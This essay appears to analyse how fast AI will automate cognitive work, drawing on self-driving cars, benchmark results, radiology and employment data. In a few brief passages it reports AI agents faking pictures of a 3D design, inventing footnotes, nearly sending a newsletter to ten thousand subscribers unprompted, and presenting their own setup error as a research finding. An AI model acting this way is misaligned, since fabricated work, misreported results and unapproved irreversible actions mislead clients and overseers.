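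Losing a bet at even odds should not change anyone's mind much. Suppose the bettor had thought it equally likely that events he forecast at 60% happen 60% of the time or only 30% of the time. The probability of ten cities failing to qualify is 40% on the first view and 70% on the second, so after losing he should give the second view a 64% chance. His estimate for another event of the same kind falls only from 45% to 41%. He also reported that his other predictions about AI had missed about equally often in each direction. In the model, errors that cancel out like this keep the estimated shared error close to zero, even when they include a late case.

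A domain's own record can mislead, though, if it covers only the early part of the work. A forecaster who had only the results of the three DARPA races would have seen no reason to expect a long delay in self-driving cars. METR's figures for software mostly measure the length of tasks that a model completes 50% or 80% of the time. It does not report a length for 99%, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other, but self-driving cars were already well past 80% reliability when their progress slowed.

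## Will the need for reliability slow cognitive work as it slowed driving?

Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that self-driving cars have progressed slowly because of the gap between a demonstration and a product (*Andrej Karpathy*). A truck drove itself on roads at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and almost thirty years later Karpathy had a faultless ride in a self-driving car. He still doesn't consider self-driving finished, because to him it means that people no longer need a driving licence.

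He thinks the gap is widest for jobs in which failure has severe consequences. He is now "extremely unimpressed" by demonstrations, especially ones prepared for him. He has slightly more faith in a system he can try himself, but even that hasn't yet faced all the situations it will meet in real use. Few engineers had probably planned for protesters stopping self-driving cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or for a Cruise car driving into wet concrete.

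### The arithmetic of the march of nines

In Karpathy's "march of nines," a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. He estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

Each extra nine means a tenth as many failures. Since 2^3.3 is about 10, the average distance between failures has to double about 3.3 times. METR's measurements give 0.6 doublings a year for Tesla's driving system and about one every four months for the desk tasks on which AI is improving quickly, so one nine takes

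driving: 3.3 / 0.6 ≈ 5.5 years

desk work: 3.3 × 4 ≈ 13 months

This assumes a constant failure rate, with a failure equally likely in any minute of work. Doubling the distance between failures then halves the share of trips that go wrong. It also assumes that the pace of doubling holds steady as failures become rarer. That is doubtful for driving, since a common fault shows up in a day of testing, while a rare one may take a million miles to appear and may have a separate cause. But Karpathy recalled Tesla gaining two nines in five years, which is about 1.3 doublings a year, more than twice METR's figure. He wasn't sure of the number of nines, so the five and a half years is only a rough estimate.

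A good demonstration requires far less reliability than human drivers achieve. Patel puts the human rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles. A car that completes 90% of its ten-mile trips fails about once every 100 miles, so to match human drivers it has to go 4,000 times as far between failures, which takes 12 doublings. That would take 20 years at 0.6 doublings a year, or four years at one doubling every four months.

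An AI system with a long time horizon can still be unreliable. The best models now complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 40 hours. Under the same assumption of a constant failure rate, they should succeed at 99% of tasks only when the tasks take a person about 35 minutes or less, and at 99.9% only when they take three and a half minutes or less. They would fail about one in fifteen half-day tasks.

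A constant failure rate may be a poor description of desk work other than programming. If the rate were constant, longer jobs would fail more often. They do in programming, but not on the Remote Labor Index, the test built from real freelance projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Perhaps AI still can't do some kinds of project, however short. If so, progress depends on learning new kinds of work as well as making fewer mistakes, and the time per nine calculated above doesn't apply.

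### Is production software like driving?

When Karpathy compares programming with driving, he is worried about production software, where a mistake can leak people's Social Security numbers and the possible harm is "almost unbounded". He excludes "vibe coding", in which someone asks an AI for a program and uses it without much attention to the code. He also thinks software is in some ways a harder problem than driving, because it covers far more kinds of work.

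Patel questioned the argument that coding needs less reliability than driving. Its supporters say driving was slow to automate because people make a serious mistake at the wheel only about every seven years, and that nobody demands seven faultless years from a programmer. Patel pointed out that AI writes code almost without stopping, so it gets through seven years' worth of work much sooner than a person would. A company running a thousand copies, each working at an engineer's pace, would get through it in under three days. A disaster that one engineer might cause once in seven years would then happen nearly three times a week.

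Reflecting on his lost bet, Christiano thought people who expect the need for reliability to delay every use of AI were relying too much on the single example of driving. Driving is known for depending on vigilance more than most jobs do. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the driver's most important task is to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Software engineers write tests and think about their code before releasing it, so they don't have to make a long series of snap judgements they can't check. He added that in most jobs, exceptional moments are more often opportunities than potential accidents.

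Christiano describes how engineers produce most code, while Karpathy worries about the code that can do serious harm. Tests find the mistakes somebody thought to test for, and a security hole is often one nobody thought of. But a company can spend far more checking the code that stores Social Security numbers than checking the office holiday calendar. Christiano's argument therefore seems right for most programming, and Karpathy's for a small but important part of it. Christiano also expects a large gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" throughout machine learning, larger than academic benchmark scores suggest.

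Checking matters so much because it changes how reliable a system must be before it is useful. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, checking an AI's attempt takes C hours, and the AI succeeds with probability p. If the person checks every attempt and redoes the failures, the average time spent is

C + (1 − p) × T

This is less than T whenever p is greater than C/T. If checking takes a tenth as long as the task, AI saves labour if it succeeds more than one time in ten. A person supervising a car has to watch the whole trip, so C equals T, and the car saves no labour until it is reliable enough to drive unwatched. Self-driving cars therefore needed nearly all their nines of reliability before they saved any labour, whereas a programmer can benefit from a system that succeeds less than 90% of the time.

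The formula holds only if the checker notices every failure. Otherwise, the cost of the missed failures has to be added, and a single leak of personal records could cancel years of savings.

### Do general models remove the hardest part?

Patel offered Karpathy another reason to think that office work will be automated faster than driving was. Language models already supply much of the basic perception and common sense that driving teams had to build, so using them in a new profession might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

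Karpathy wasn't sure how much a general model gives developers without extra work. He agreed that it helps, and that a single-purpose system may be harder to build because it can't draw on a larger one. But he thought language models still made many mistakes and had many gaps that somebody would have to fill.

The models have improved a lot in the year since. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they do with a computer, and he thinks Anthropic's newest model almost meets that definition. He says it still falls well behind people in some important areas, but that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. This supports Patel on common sense. The change may also make checking harder. A reviewer can easily look up an invented court case, but needs good judgement to see that a contract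 protects the client against the wrong risk.

Patel also said that the computer in a car has to react almost at once, which limits the size of the model it can run. Karpathy thought this was roughly right. He expected office work to have some limits on response time too, because companies will have to supply enormous amounts of computing to serve everyone.

The best models now use the extra time that office work allows. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a leading set of benchmarks, and took more than four minutes to begin its answer. He thinks such a model suits jobs like analysing legal documents overnight. It would be too slow to handle a road junction or to help a customer waiting on the phone. Patel's point about time is therefore strong for drafting and research, but weak for any job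 done in live conversation.

Patel said that a robotaxi company has to build another car each time it expands its fleet by one, while running another session of an AI model costs little. Karpathy agreed, and said that software is "a million times easier" to change than anything physical. This is a reason to expect faster deployment once a system is good enough, but not a reason to expect that a system will be good enough sooner. Karpathy also wondered what in office work would be equivalent to the traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet and the remote worker whom passengers never see.

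He may have been too pessimistic about the cars themselves. In October 2025 he called their deployments minimal and said that Waymo's service wasn't economical. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that Waymo already worked very well and would become economical. Waymo has since expanded to many more cities, which supports Zvi's claim that it works well, but whether it will become economical is still unsettled.

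### Six properties to check in any job

A forecaster can ask whether a profession has the properties that made reliability so important in driving, rather than whether it is like driving in general. The entries below are rough judgements about typical work.

| | Driving | Programming | Legal drafting | Medical diagnosis | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the worst error | Death | From almost nothing to millions of leaked records | A lost case or a ruinous contract | Death | Usually a refund or a lost customer |
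| Can people undo the error? | No | Usually, but not a leak | Usually, until someone signs or files | Only if they notice in time | Usually |
| Cost of checking | As long as the trip | Low where good tests exist | Moderate: a lawyer reads the draft and its sources | High: a doctor repeats the reading | Moderate: someone reviews the conversation |
| Time to respond | A second or two | Hours or days | Hours to weeks | Minutes to days | Seconds by phone, hours by email |
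| Frequency of rare cases | Low per trip, daily for a large fleet | High: every company has its own rules | Low in standard contracts, high in unusual deals | Low per disease, substantial over all diseases | A steady minority of requests |
| Can a person take over cheaply? | Not while the car is moving | Yes | Yes, unless a deadline is close | Yes, if a doctor is available | Yes, by transferring the customer |

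Driving has the unfavourable answer in almost every row, including the one on rare cases when the whole fleet is counted. Suppose a strange situation occurs once every 100,000 miles. Most drivers would meet it once in several years, but Waymo's cars, which drive 3.9 million miles a week, would meet it about 39 times a week. A widely used AI legal assistant would face the same problem, because thousands of firms would rely on one system with the same weaknesses.

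The need for reliability varies more among programming tasks than it does between programming and the average job in the other columns. A prototype that nobody depends on needs almost no reliability. A change to a payment system is like driving in how much harm the worst error can do, but an engineer can take a day to test the change, try it on 1% of customers and reverse it if something breaks.

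Lawyers have plenty of time to check a draft, but errors can stay hidden. A badly worded clause may do no harm for five years and then decide a lawsuit. Lawyers can correct it before the parties sign, but afterwards only if the other side agrees. AI is therefore useful for first drafts long before a client can safely do without the lawyer.

Medical diagnosis is desk work, but it is closer to driving than programming is. A radiologist who checks an AI's reading has to look at the same scan, so checking takes nearly as long as doing the reading and the AI saves little time. The AI saves much more time if the hospital trusts it to clear some scans without a doctor, but then a missed tumour can kill someone. Diagnosis does have one large advantage over driving, which is that a doctor who is unsure can often order another test.

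Customer support is the most forgiving of the five. According to Zvi's summary of the interview, Karpathy expects AI in many jobs to handle about 80% of the volume and pass the rest to people, and he considers call centres a better example of this than radiology. Suppose an AI can solve 800 of 1,000 calls. If it recognises 190 of the 200 hard calls and transfers them to staff who solve them, only 10 callers get a wrong answer, so the service is 99% reliable even though the AI can do only 80% of the work. If it recognises only half of the hard calls, 100 callers get a wrong answer and reliability falls to 90%.

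An easy handover therefore helps only if the system can detect when it needs one. Waymo's cars can request remote assistance, but that did not help when they failed to detect that a freeway lane was closed.

One job can also contain both safe and dangerous actions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a researcher's attempt to have AI agents copy a finished article into a newsletter. One agent left out some footnotes and invented others, which the researcher could easily have corrected. It then moved the cursor over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers, but he intervened before anything was sent. An employer can manage this kind of risk by having AI prepare the article and a person send it. The work of driving a moving car can't be divided this way, because steering is both the routine part and the dangerous part.

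### What freelance projects show

The Remote Labor Index is a fairly direct test of whether AI's work is good enough to sell. It contains 240 projects from the freelance site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work, after comparing it with the professional's.

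新智元 reports that the best score had risen from 2.5% to 16.1% by July 2026. It then reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in a year, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%. AI is still below 90% success, the first of the "nines" used to measure reliability.

The checking formula gives a more useful reading of these scores. Suppose a client needs one hour to check a typical project and a professional needs 11.5 hours to redo each failure from scratch.

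| Share of projects done acceptably | Average human hours per project |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | 12.2 |
| 16.1% (July 2026) | 10.6 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | 7.8 |
| 90% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 1.0 |

In October 2025, AI would have wasted this client's time. In November 2026, it would have saved about a third of the labour, although it still failed more often than it succeeded. Most of the remaining benefit comes from raising reliability to 90%, and going from 90% to 99.9% saves little more than an hour. To save the last hour, the client would have to stop checking the AI's work, and only then would reliability beyond 90% matter as much as it does for a car.

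The estimate of an hour for checking may be too low. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the index, tried replacing the human judges with AI. According to 新智元, the AI judges overestimated one newer model's success rate almost threefold and another's about two and a half times. In one project, a model had submitted fake pictures of a three-dimensional design, and a judge or client could discover this only by opening the design itself and inspecting its shape.

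AI checkers were still useful during the work. The July test paired each working agent with a critic that opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and returned the work for revision until it passed or the budget ran out. Driving leaves no time for this kind of revision. The Center for AI Safety thinks the critics helped turn extra spending into better work. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project, against $50 for the other models, so part of its lead may have come from the larger budget.

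### What programming tests show

A program can pass all its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that relies on automatic tests. They could accept a change or send it back because it failed at its main purpose, broke other code or was badly written.

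They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Even experts apply the standard of "good enough" somewhat inconsistently, so a fair test can't expect AI to satisfy every reviewer. METR allowed for this by expressing the AI scores as a percentage of the human score.

The company Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark around the same problem. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have already shown they can write correct code, so a benchmark should test whether a maintainer would accept it. Version 1.1 combined hidden tests with requirements written by maintainers on matters such as style and project conventions. Epoch AI's review of that version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, finds too little information to judge whether the benchmark is sound. On version 2.0, released in October 2026, Fable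 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in Anthropic's comparison.

Private company code seems to be harder still. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from companies' own systems, such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new service. Fable 5.1 solved 38.8%. The sample is very small and Specific Labs sells its own services, but the result fits Karpathy's view that production software is harder than a demonstration suggests. It is also evidence against attributing the gap to rare errors, since a system that fails most tasks is failing at ordinary work.

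### What office work shows

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

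A system with a score like this can still be far from finishing the job. An AI that meets each of a task's ten requirements 95% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all ten only about 60% of the time. The requirements it misses may also be the hardest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. An assistant that misunderstands its own mistake like this can't be relied on to ask for help.

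The study also gives an example of AI becoming reliable enough to use. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The model didn't have to succeed every time because anyone can spot a bad chart at a glance and ask for another.

There is less evidence about legal work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks in corporate law, investment banking and consulting that take professionals several hours. The best agent scored 75.5% across the three fields combined. This is weak evidence about how often a law firm could use a draft without major changes, because the score isn't specific to law and Mercor sells its expertise to businesses.

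### Proofs instead of nines

For some software, formal proof can replace the slow, step-by-step improvement in reliability. An engineer states a property in a formal language, for example that a program will never read memory outside its own area. An AI writes a proof of it, and a small, trusted program checks every step. The proof covers all the inputs in its scope, including rare ones that nobody would have thought to test.

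Such proofs used to take too much expert labour for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. Anthropic also reports that its newest models put the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours. The effort of checking, which keeps C close to T in driving, almost disappears here.

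A proof's usefulness depends on what it proves. Some of the proofs from October cover only inputs up to a set size, and a program that never misuses its memory can still charge the wrong customer. Proofs therefore address the part of Karpathy's worry about leaks that involves faults an engineer can describe exactly, but they don't help when a company has misunderstood what its customers need.

Lawyers and doctors can't state most of their aims formally, so they have to judge reliability from experience. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, someone needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure, and each tenfold reduction in the failure rate requires ten times as many. A customer-support company could collect 3,000 cases in a day. A law firm might draft 3,000 contracts within a few years, but it could take much longer to find out whether any contained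 a serious mistake.

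## Does job loss follow once a system works?

Radiology is a cognitive profession because radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans, mostly at a computer. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, American hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

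The economist Joshua Gans was there when Hinton made the argument, and remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he found it compelling himself. He now separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over the diagnostic task, but his advice also depended on what hospitals, insurers and patients would do, which was outside his expertise. He inferred job loss directly from the date he expected AI to be capable of the task, without considering what would happen in between.

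American radiologists spend five or six years in specialist training, so if hospitals had followed the advice and taken no trainees after 2016, the last group would have qualified in about 2021. The American College of Radiology reports that 2.5% of radiologists left the workforce in 2022. Five years of losses at that rate would have left the country with about 12% fewer radiologists in 2026 than in 2021.

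### What the systems could do

Computers had been helping to read scans for almost twenty years when Hinton spoke. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying for its use in 2001, and by 2010 it was used on about 74% of American mammograms. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes the poor results. In a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, doctors at the seven clinics that had adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists using the software spotted barely half of the cancers, while those without it spotted 68%. Many of those using it seem to have assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer.

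Mammography software was therefore widely deployed before it could do the job. Newer systems based on neural networks are much better. CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists and could classify an image in under a second. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Hinton's five-year forecast was about right for test performance on many single findings.

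Most of these models detect one kind of abnormality in one kind of image, such as a broken rib in a chest scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of hospital scans. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a hospital uses a model trained elsewhere. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

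Radiology AI may be becoming less narrow. HLTH (2026) describes a model, trained on 8 million pairs of chest X-rays and reports, that drafts the whole report. Reviewers accepted 70.5% of its drafts without changes, compared with 73.3% of radiologists' reports. In June 2026 the FDA gave two products of this kind "breakthrough" status (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). A radiologist still reviews each draft from both products.

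Radiology is weaker evidence than people often assume for the claim that jobs survive once AI can do the work, because for most of the past decade, AI could do only scattered pieces of a radiologist's work.

### Numbers, vacancies and pay

Every count shows a rise in the number of radiologists, though the counts cover different years. The American College of Radiology finds a rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. A Yale study, described in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*, finds a rise of 12% between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306. This barely outpaced population growth, raising the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans from 11.1 to 11.5. Growth was much faster at the Mayo Clinic, a large medical centre in Minnesota, where *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the radiology staff had grown by 55% since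 Hinton's forecast, to more than 400.

These counts are a weaker guide to demand than they seem. The number of radiologists depends on how many training places hospitals offer and how many people retire, so it would hardly have fallen within a few years even if AI had halved the need for them. Vacancies and pay should react sooner. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 7,469 radiologist jobs were advertised in May 2026, and that 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days.

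Works in Progress puts radiologists' average pay in 2025 at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. US consumer prices rose roughly 36% over that decade, so the real increase was about 9%. Other surveys give higher figures for 2025. The most recent, covered in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*, puts their average pay at $609,684, up 6.6% in a year when doctors' pay overall rose 2%. Employers would have little reason to outbid each other for radiologists if they expected to need fewer of them soon.

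But part of the shortage has nothing to do with AI. The share of radiologists leaving each year more than doubled between 2014 and 2022, and the population is ageing. We can infer from radiologists' pay that AI hasn't yet reduced demand enough to outweigh these pressures, but not what demand would have been without AI.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

The most common explanation is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on things like supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

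Suppose AI took over all of the reading and left everything else as it was. If reading takes up a share f of the time that each scan requires, a radiologist could then handle 1 / (1 − f) times as many scans. With f = 0.36, that is

1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

If radiologists spend 36% of their time on images (f = 0.36), hospitals would need 56% more scans to keep every radiologist busy. The answer is very sensitive to f. A reader of Works in Progress objected to the 36% figure because the study counted meals in its total and included radiologists who teach or who perform procedures with needles and catheters. He thought a typical radiologist spends most of the day on images. With f = 0.6, hospitals would need two and a half times as many scans.

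A rise of about 56% would have a precedent. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, which raised radiologists' productivity at one Vancouver hospital by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. For patients sent home from emergency departments, the typical wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, and American imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Works in Progress reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

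But faster reading was probably not the only reason for the growth. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* cites research attributing some of today's demand to doctors who order scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. States that reduced this legal risk had less imaging. That demand would have grown even if reading had stayed slow, and it may not keep growing as AI improves.

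Law and insurance are the other large causes. To sell a tool that assists doctors, a company only has to show the FDA that it works as well as tools already on the market. To sell one that works alone, the company must also show that the tool will reject any scan it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few that have passed. It may examine only adults without an earlier diagnosis, needs two photographs above a set resolution, and must refer the patient to a specialist if the images are poor. In April 2026 the FDA turned down a company's request to exempt some diagnostic AI from review before sale (BioWorld, 2026).

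Even after a tool is approved, someone has to pay for its mistakes. Many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, since a faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anybody noticed. The maker of IDx-DR solved this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors, provided they follow the label exactly. The US public insurers, Medicare and Medicaid, pay for a scan only if a doctor does the final reading, so a hospital that let AI read scans alone would save the doctor's salary but lose that payment.

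People in the field disagree about how much these rules are holding back. *NYC hospital chief says AI could replace many radiologists if regulations change* (Jacobs) quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, as saying that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" immediately if the rules allowed it. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Katz has a budget to balance and the radiologists who disagree with him have a profession to protect. Some of the rules also reflect limits in the technology. A regulator who demands proof that a tool can recognise a blurred image is responding to a real weakness, and would presumably relax the requirement if developers fixed it. But even a perfect tool would fail the payment rule.

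### Hinton's revision

Hinton told Lohr by email in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He wrote that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists working with AI to do most image interpretation within a few years, and much more efficiently.

This fairly corrects the prediction, and it leaves the advice without support. If radiologists become much more efficient, the number hospitals need could rise or fall, depending on how many more scans doctors order. Hinton's new forecast is about how the work will be done, so someone deciding whether to enter the profession would still have to guess at the demand for radiologists.

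Gans argues that radiology should reassure other workers because it looked more exposed than almost any other job, yet it is a canary that is still alive. That reasoning works only if automation would displace radiologists before other workers. Radiologists have protections that copywriters lack: a medical licence, insurers who insist on a human signature, and public programmes that pay only for a human reading. Content moderation, the job of removing forbidden posts from social media, looked about as exposed as radiology, but Works in Progress reports that machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

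### Taxis and chatbots

After about seventeen years of development, Waymo gives about half a million rides a week. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, more than a billion people use AI. Research cited by Chicago Booth Review found that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet.

Part of the reason is cost. Dwarkesh Patel and Andrej Karpathy agreed that adding a taxi costs more than adding a session of a model, since the taxi requires another car and the session needs only some computing time. But Karpathy warned that law, insurance and public resistance, which have all slowed the taxis, would have equivalents in office work. Radiology already has equivalents of the legal and insurance obstacles. It also has an equivalent of the remote worker whom a robotaxi's passengers never see, in the doctor who signs a report drafted by software.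 Public resistance has a long history. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects.

The number of users also overstates how much work AI does, as the gap between users and working hours in 2024 showed. Similarly, Works in Progress cites an estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying or using it reported a high degree of success.

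### Electric factories

Arvind Narayanan expects the effects of a system to lag behind its use by decades. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he argues that breakthroughs may take especially long to deploy because nothing around them is ready for them. His example is the electrification of factories, which took about 40 years.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts connected every machine to it. The machines that needed the most power stood closest to the engine, regardless of the order of the work. At first, most factory owners who tried electricity replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shaft, which saved some coal but changed little else. The economic historian Paul David explained in 1990 that the large gains came later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work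 and put up lighter, single-story buildings. They also had to train managers and workers to run such a factory, and few owners wanted to tear down a steam-powered one that still made money.

A law firm that has AI write first drafts, but still has the same partners review them at the same hourly rates, has done roughly what those first owners did. To gain more, it might have to charge by the contract, let clients ask the software routine questions directly, and find another way to train juniors who no longer draft.

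Software has already spread far faster than motors did. Owners had to buy motors and put up buildings, but an office worker can open a chatbot on a computer she already has. This removes the part of the 40 years that went into equipment, but people still need time to redesign their work, and nobody has a good estimate of how the 40 years divide between the two. AI might also help with the redesign, which electricity could not.

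Rodney Brooks puts numbers on the stages. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates four processes that he thinks people confuse:

| Process | How long it takes, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| Turning a new research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Hype | Often a year or so to go from obscurity to advertisements on buses |
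| Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use |

Brooks's example of slow software adoption is Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991 and that Microsoft adopted only in 2012. Microsoft sold the main competing product, so it was likely to be among the last to adopt Linux, and an earlier milestone would have made adoption look faster. AI is also already an exception to the 20-year rule if "mass adoption" means people using it. The rule can hold only if Brooks means businesses that have rebuilt their work around the software, which he does mention as a reason for delay.

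A reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years. Brooks answered that the reader was mistakenly thinking "this time is different", as people had in all of his examples. That is a good reason for suspicion, but he chose the examples himself and would not have included a fast technology. *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026) adds the case of steam. Steam engines were pumping water out of coal mines from 1712, but it took another 57 years to invent the improvement that made them efficient enough to power factories. The engine that factory owners needed didn't exist during those years, so the delay wasn't caused by slow adoption. The long delays in such histories therefore include both late invention and slow adoption, and a forecaster who already has a working system should count only the time spent on adoption.

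In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended his view that change will be gradual "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also pointed out that rapid change has reached programmers and AI researchers first, which makes programming the best place to look for early job losses.

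### Programmers and other exposed workers in 2026

Dario Amodei has warned that AI could push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The overall figures show no sign of this. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, finds that in September the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job was still close to its record high. He doubts that some other boom is hiding losses from AI, because tariffs and a war with Iran should, if anything, have lowered employment.

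Smith also cites figures from August 2026 showing that software developers' share of the American labour force is near its highest ever and rising steeply, although AI now writes much of their code. He explains this using a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Automation displaces people from some tasks, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the remaining tasks, and it can create new ones. Developers now spend more time deciding what AI should write, checking the result and fitting it into a product. Some companies that thought AI could replace many of their engineers have had to hire people back, though Smith describes this evidence as anecdotal.

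The overall employment rate is a very imprecise measure of job loss in a single occupation. About one American worker in a hundred is a software developer, so if a fifth of those jobs disappeared and nobody found other work, total employment would fall by 0.2%. That drop would be hard to notice alongside the effects of a tariff. The developers' share of the labour force is better evidence, but it doesn't distinguish a graduate looking for a first job from an engineer with twenty years' experience.

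A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations with more and less exposure to AI, controlling for how each firm was doing overall. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. By July 2025, employment of software developers in that age group was almost 20% below its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

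In Denmark, by contrast, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, including developers, accountants and lawyers, and could rule out effects larger than about 1%. They surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average.

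These results conflict less than they appear to. The Danish survey is well suited to showing what happens to people who already have jobs, but less suited to detecting graduates whom nobody hired. It also ended earlier. The Stanford result is also consistent with the rising total number of developers. If 10 of every 100 developers are under 26, and their number falls by 20% while the number of older developers rises by 5%, the total still rises from 100 to 102.5 (8 + 94.5).

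The cause of the fall is harder to establish. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, and such cuts often affect beginners first. Controlling for how well each firm was doing accounts for part of this, but not for cases where a firm cut junior programmers and kept junior nurses for reasons unrelated to AI. Employers' announcements don't settle the question either. Snap and Block have both cited AI when laying off thousands of people, but investors may prefer that explanation to an admission of having hired too many.

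Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, suspects that medical imaging has the same problem, with AI taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn from. The article's figures don't show this. They cover the technologists who operate the scanners. The San Francisco area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than normal for its size. Jones directs workforce training at one of the area's largest hospitals and argues for starting that training earlier. Still, if AI does remove the first step of a career, it would take ten years or more to affect the number of experienced people.

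### Which delays would recur in an office?

Several things that slowed driverless taxis have no close equivalent in office work. An operator has to buy the cars, find somewhere to charge and clean them, and replace them when they wear out. Private drivers keep a car for years after a better one goes on sale. By contrast, an accountancy firm can give AI to its whole staff in a week if the data centres have enough capacity.

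Self-driving services open one city at a time, and radiology tools face a very similar delay. Their accuracy can drop so much between hospitals that each hospital has to test a tool on its own scanners and patients before relying on it. Companies' private code and law firms' old contracts vary in the same way. General models should reduce this testing because they depend less on examples from one place, but someone still has to check them at each site.

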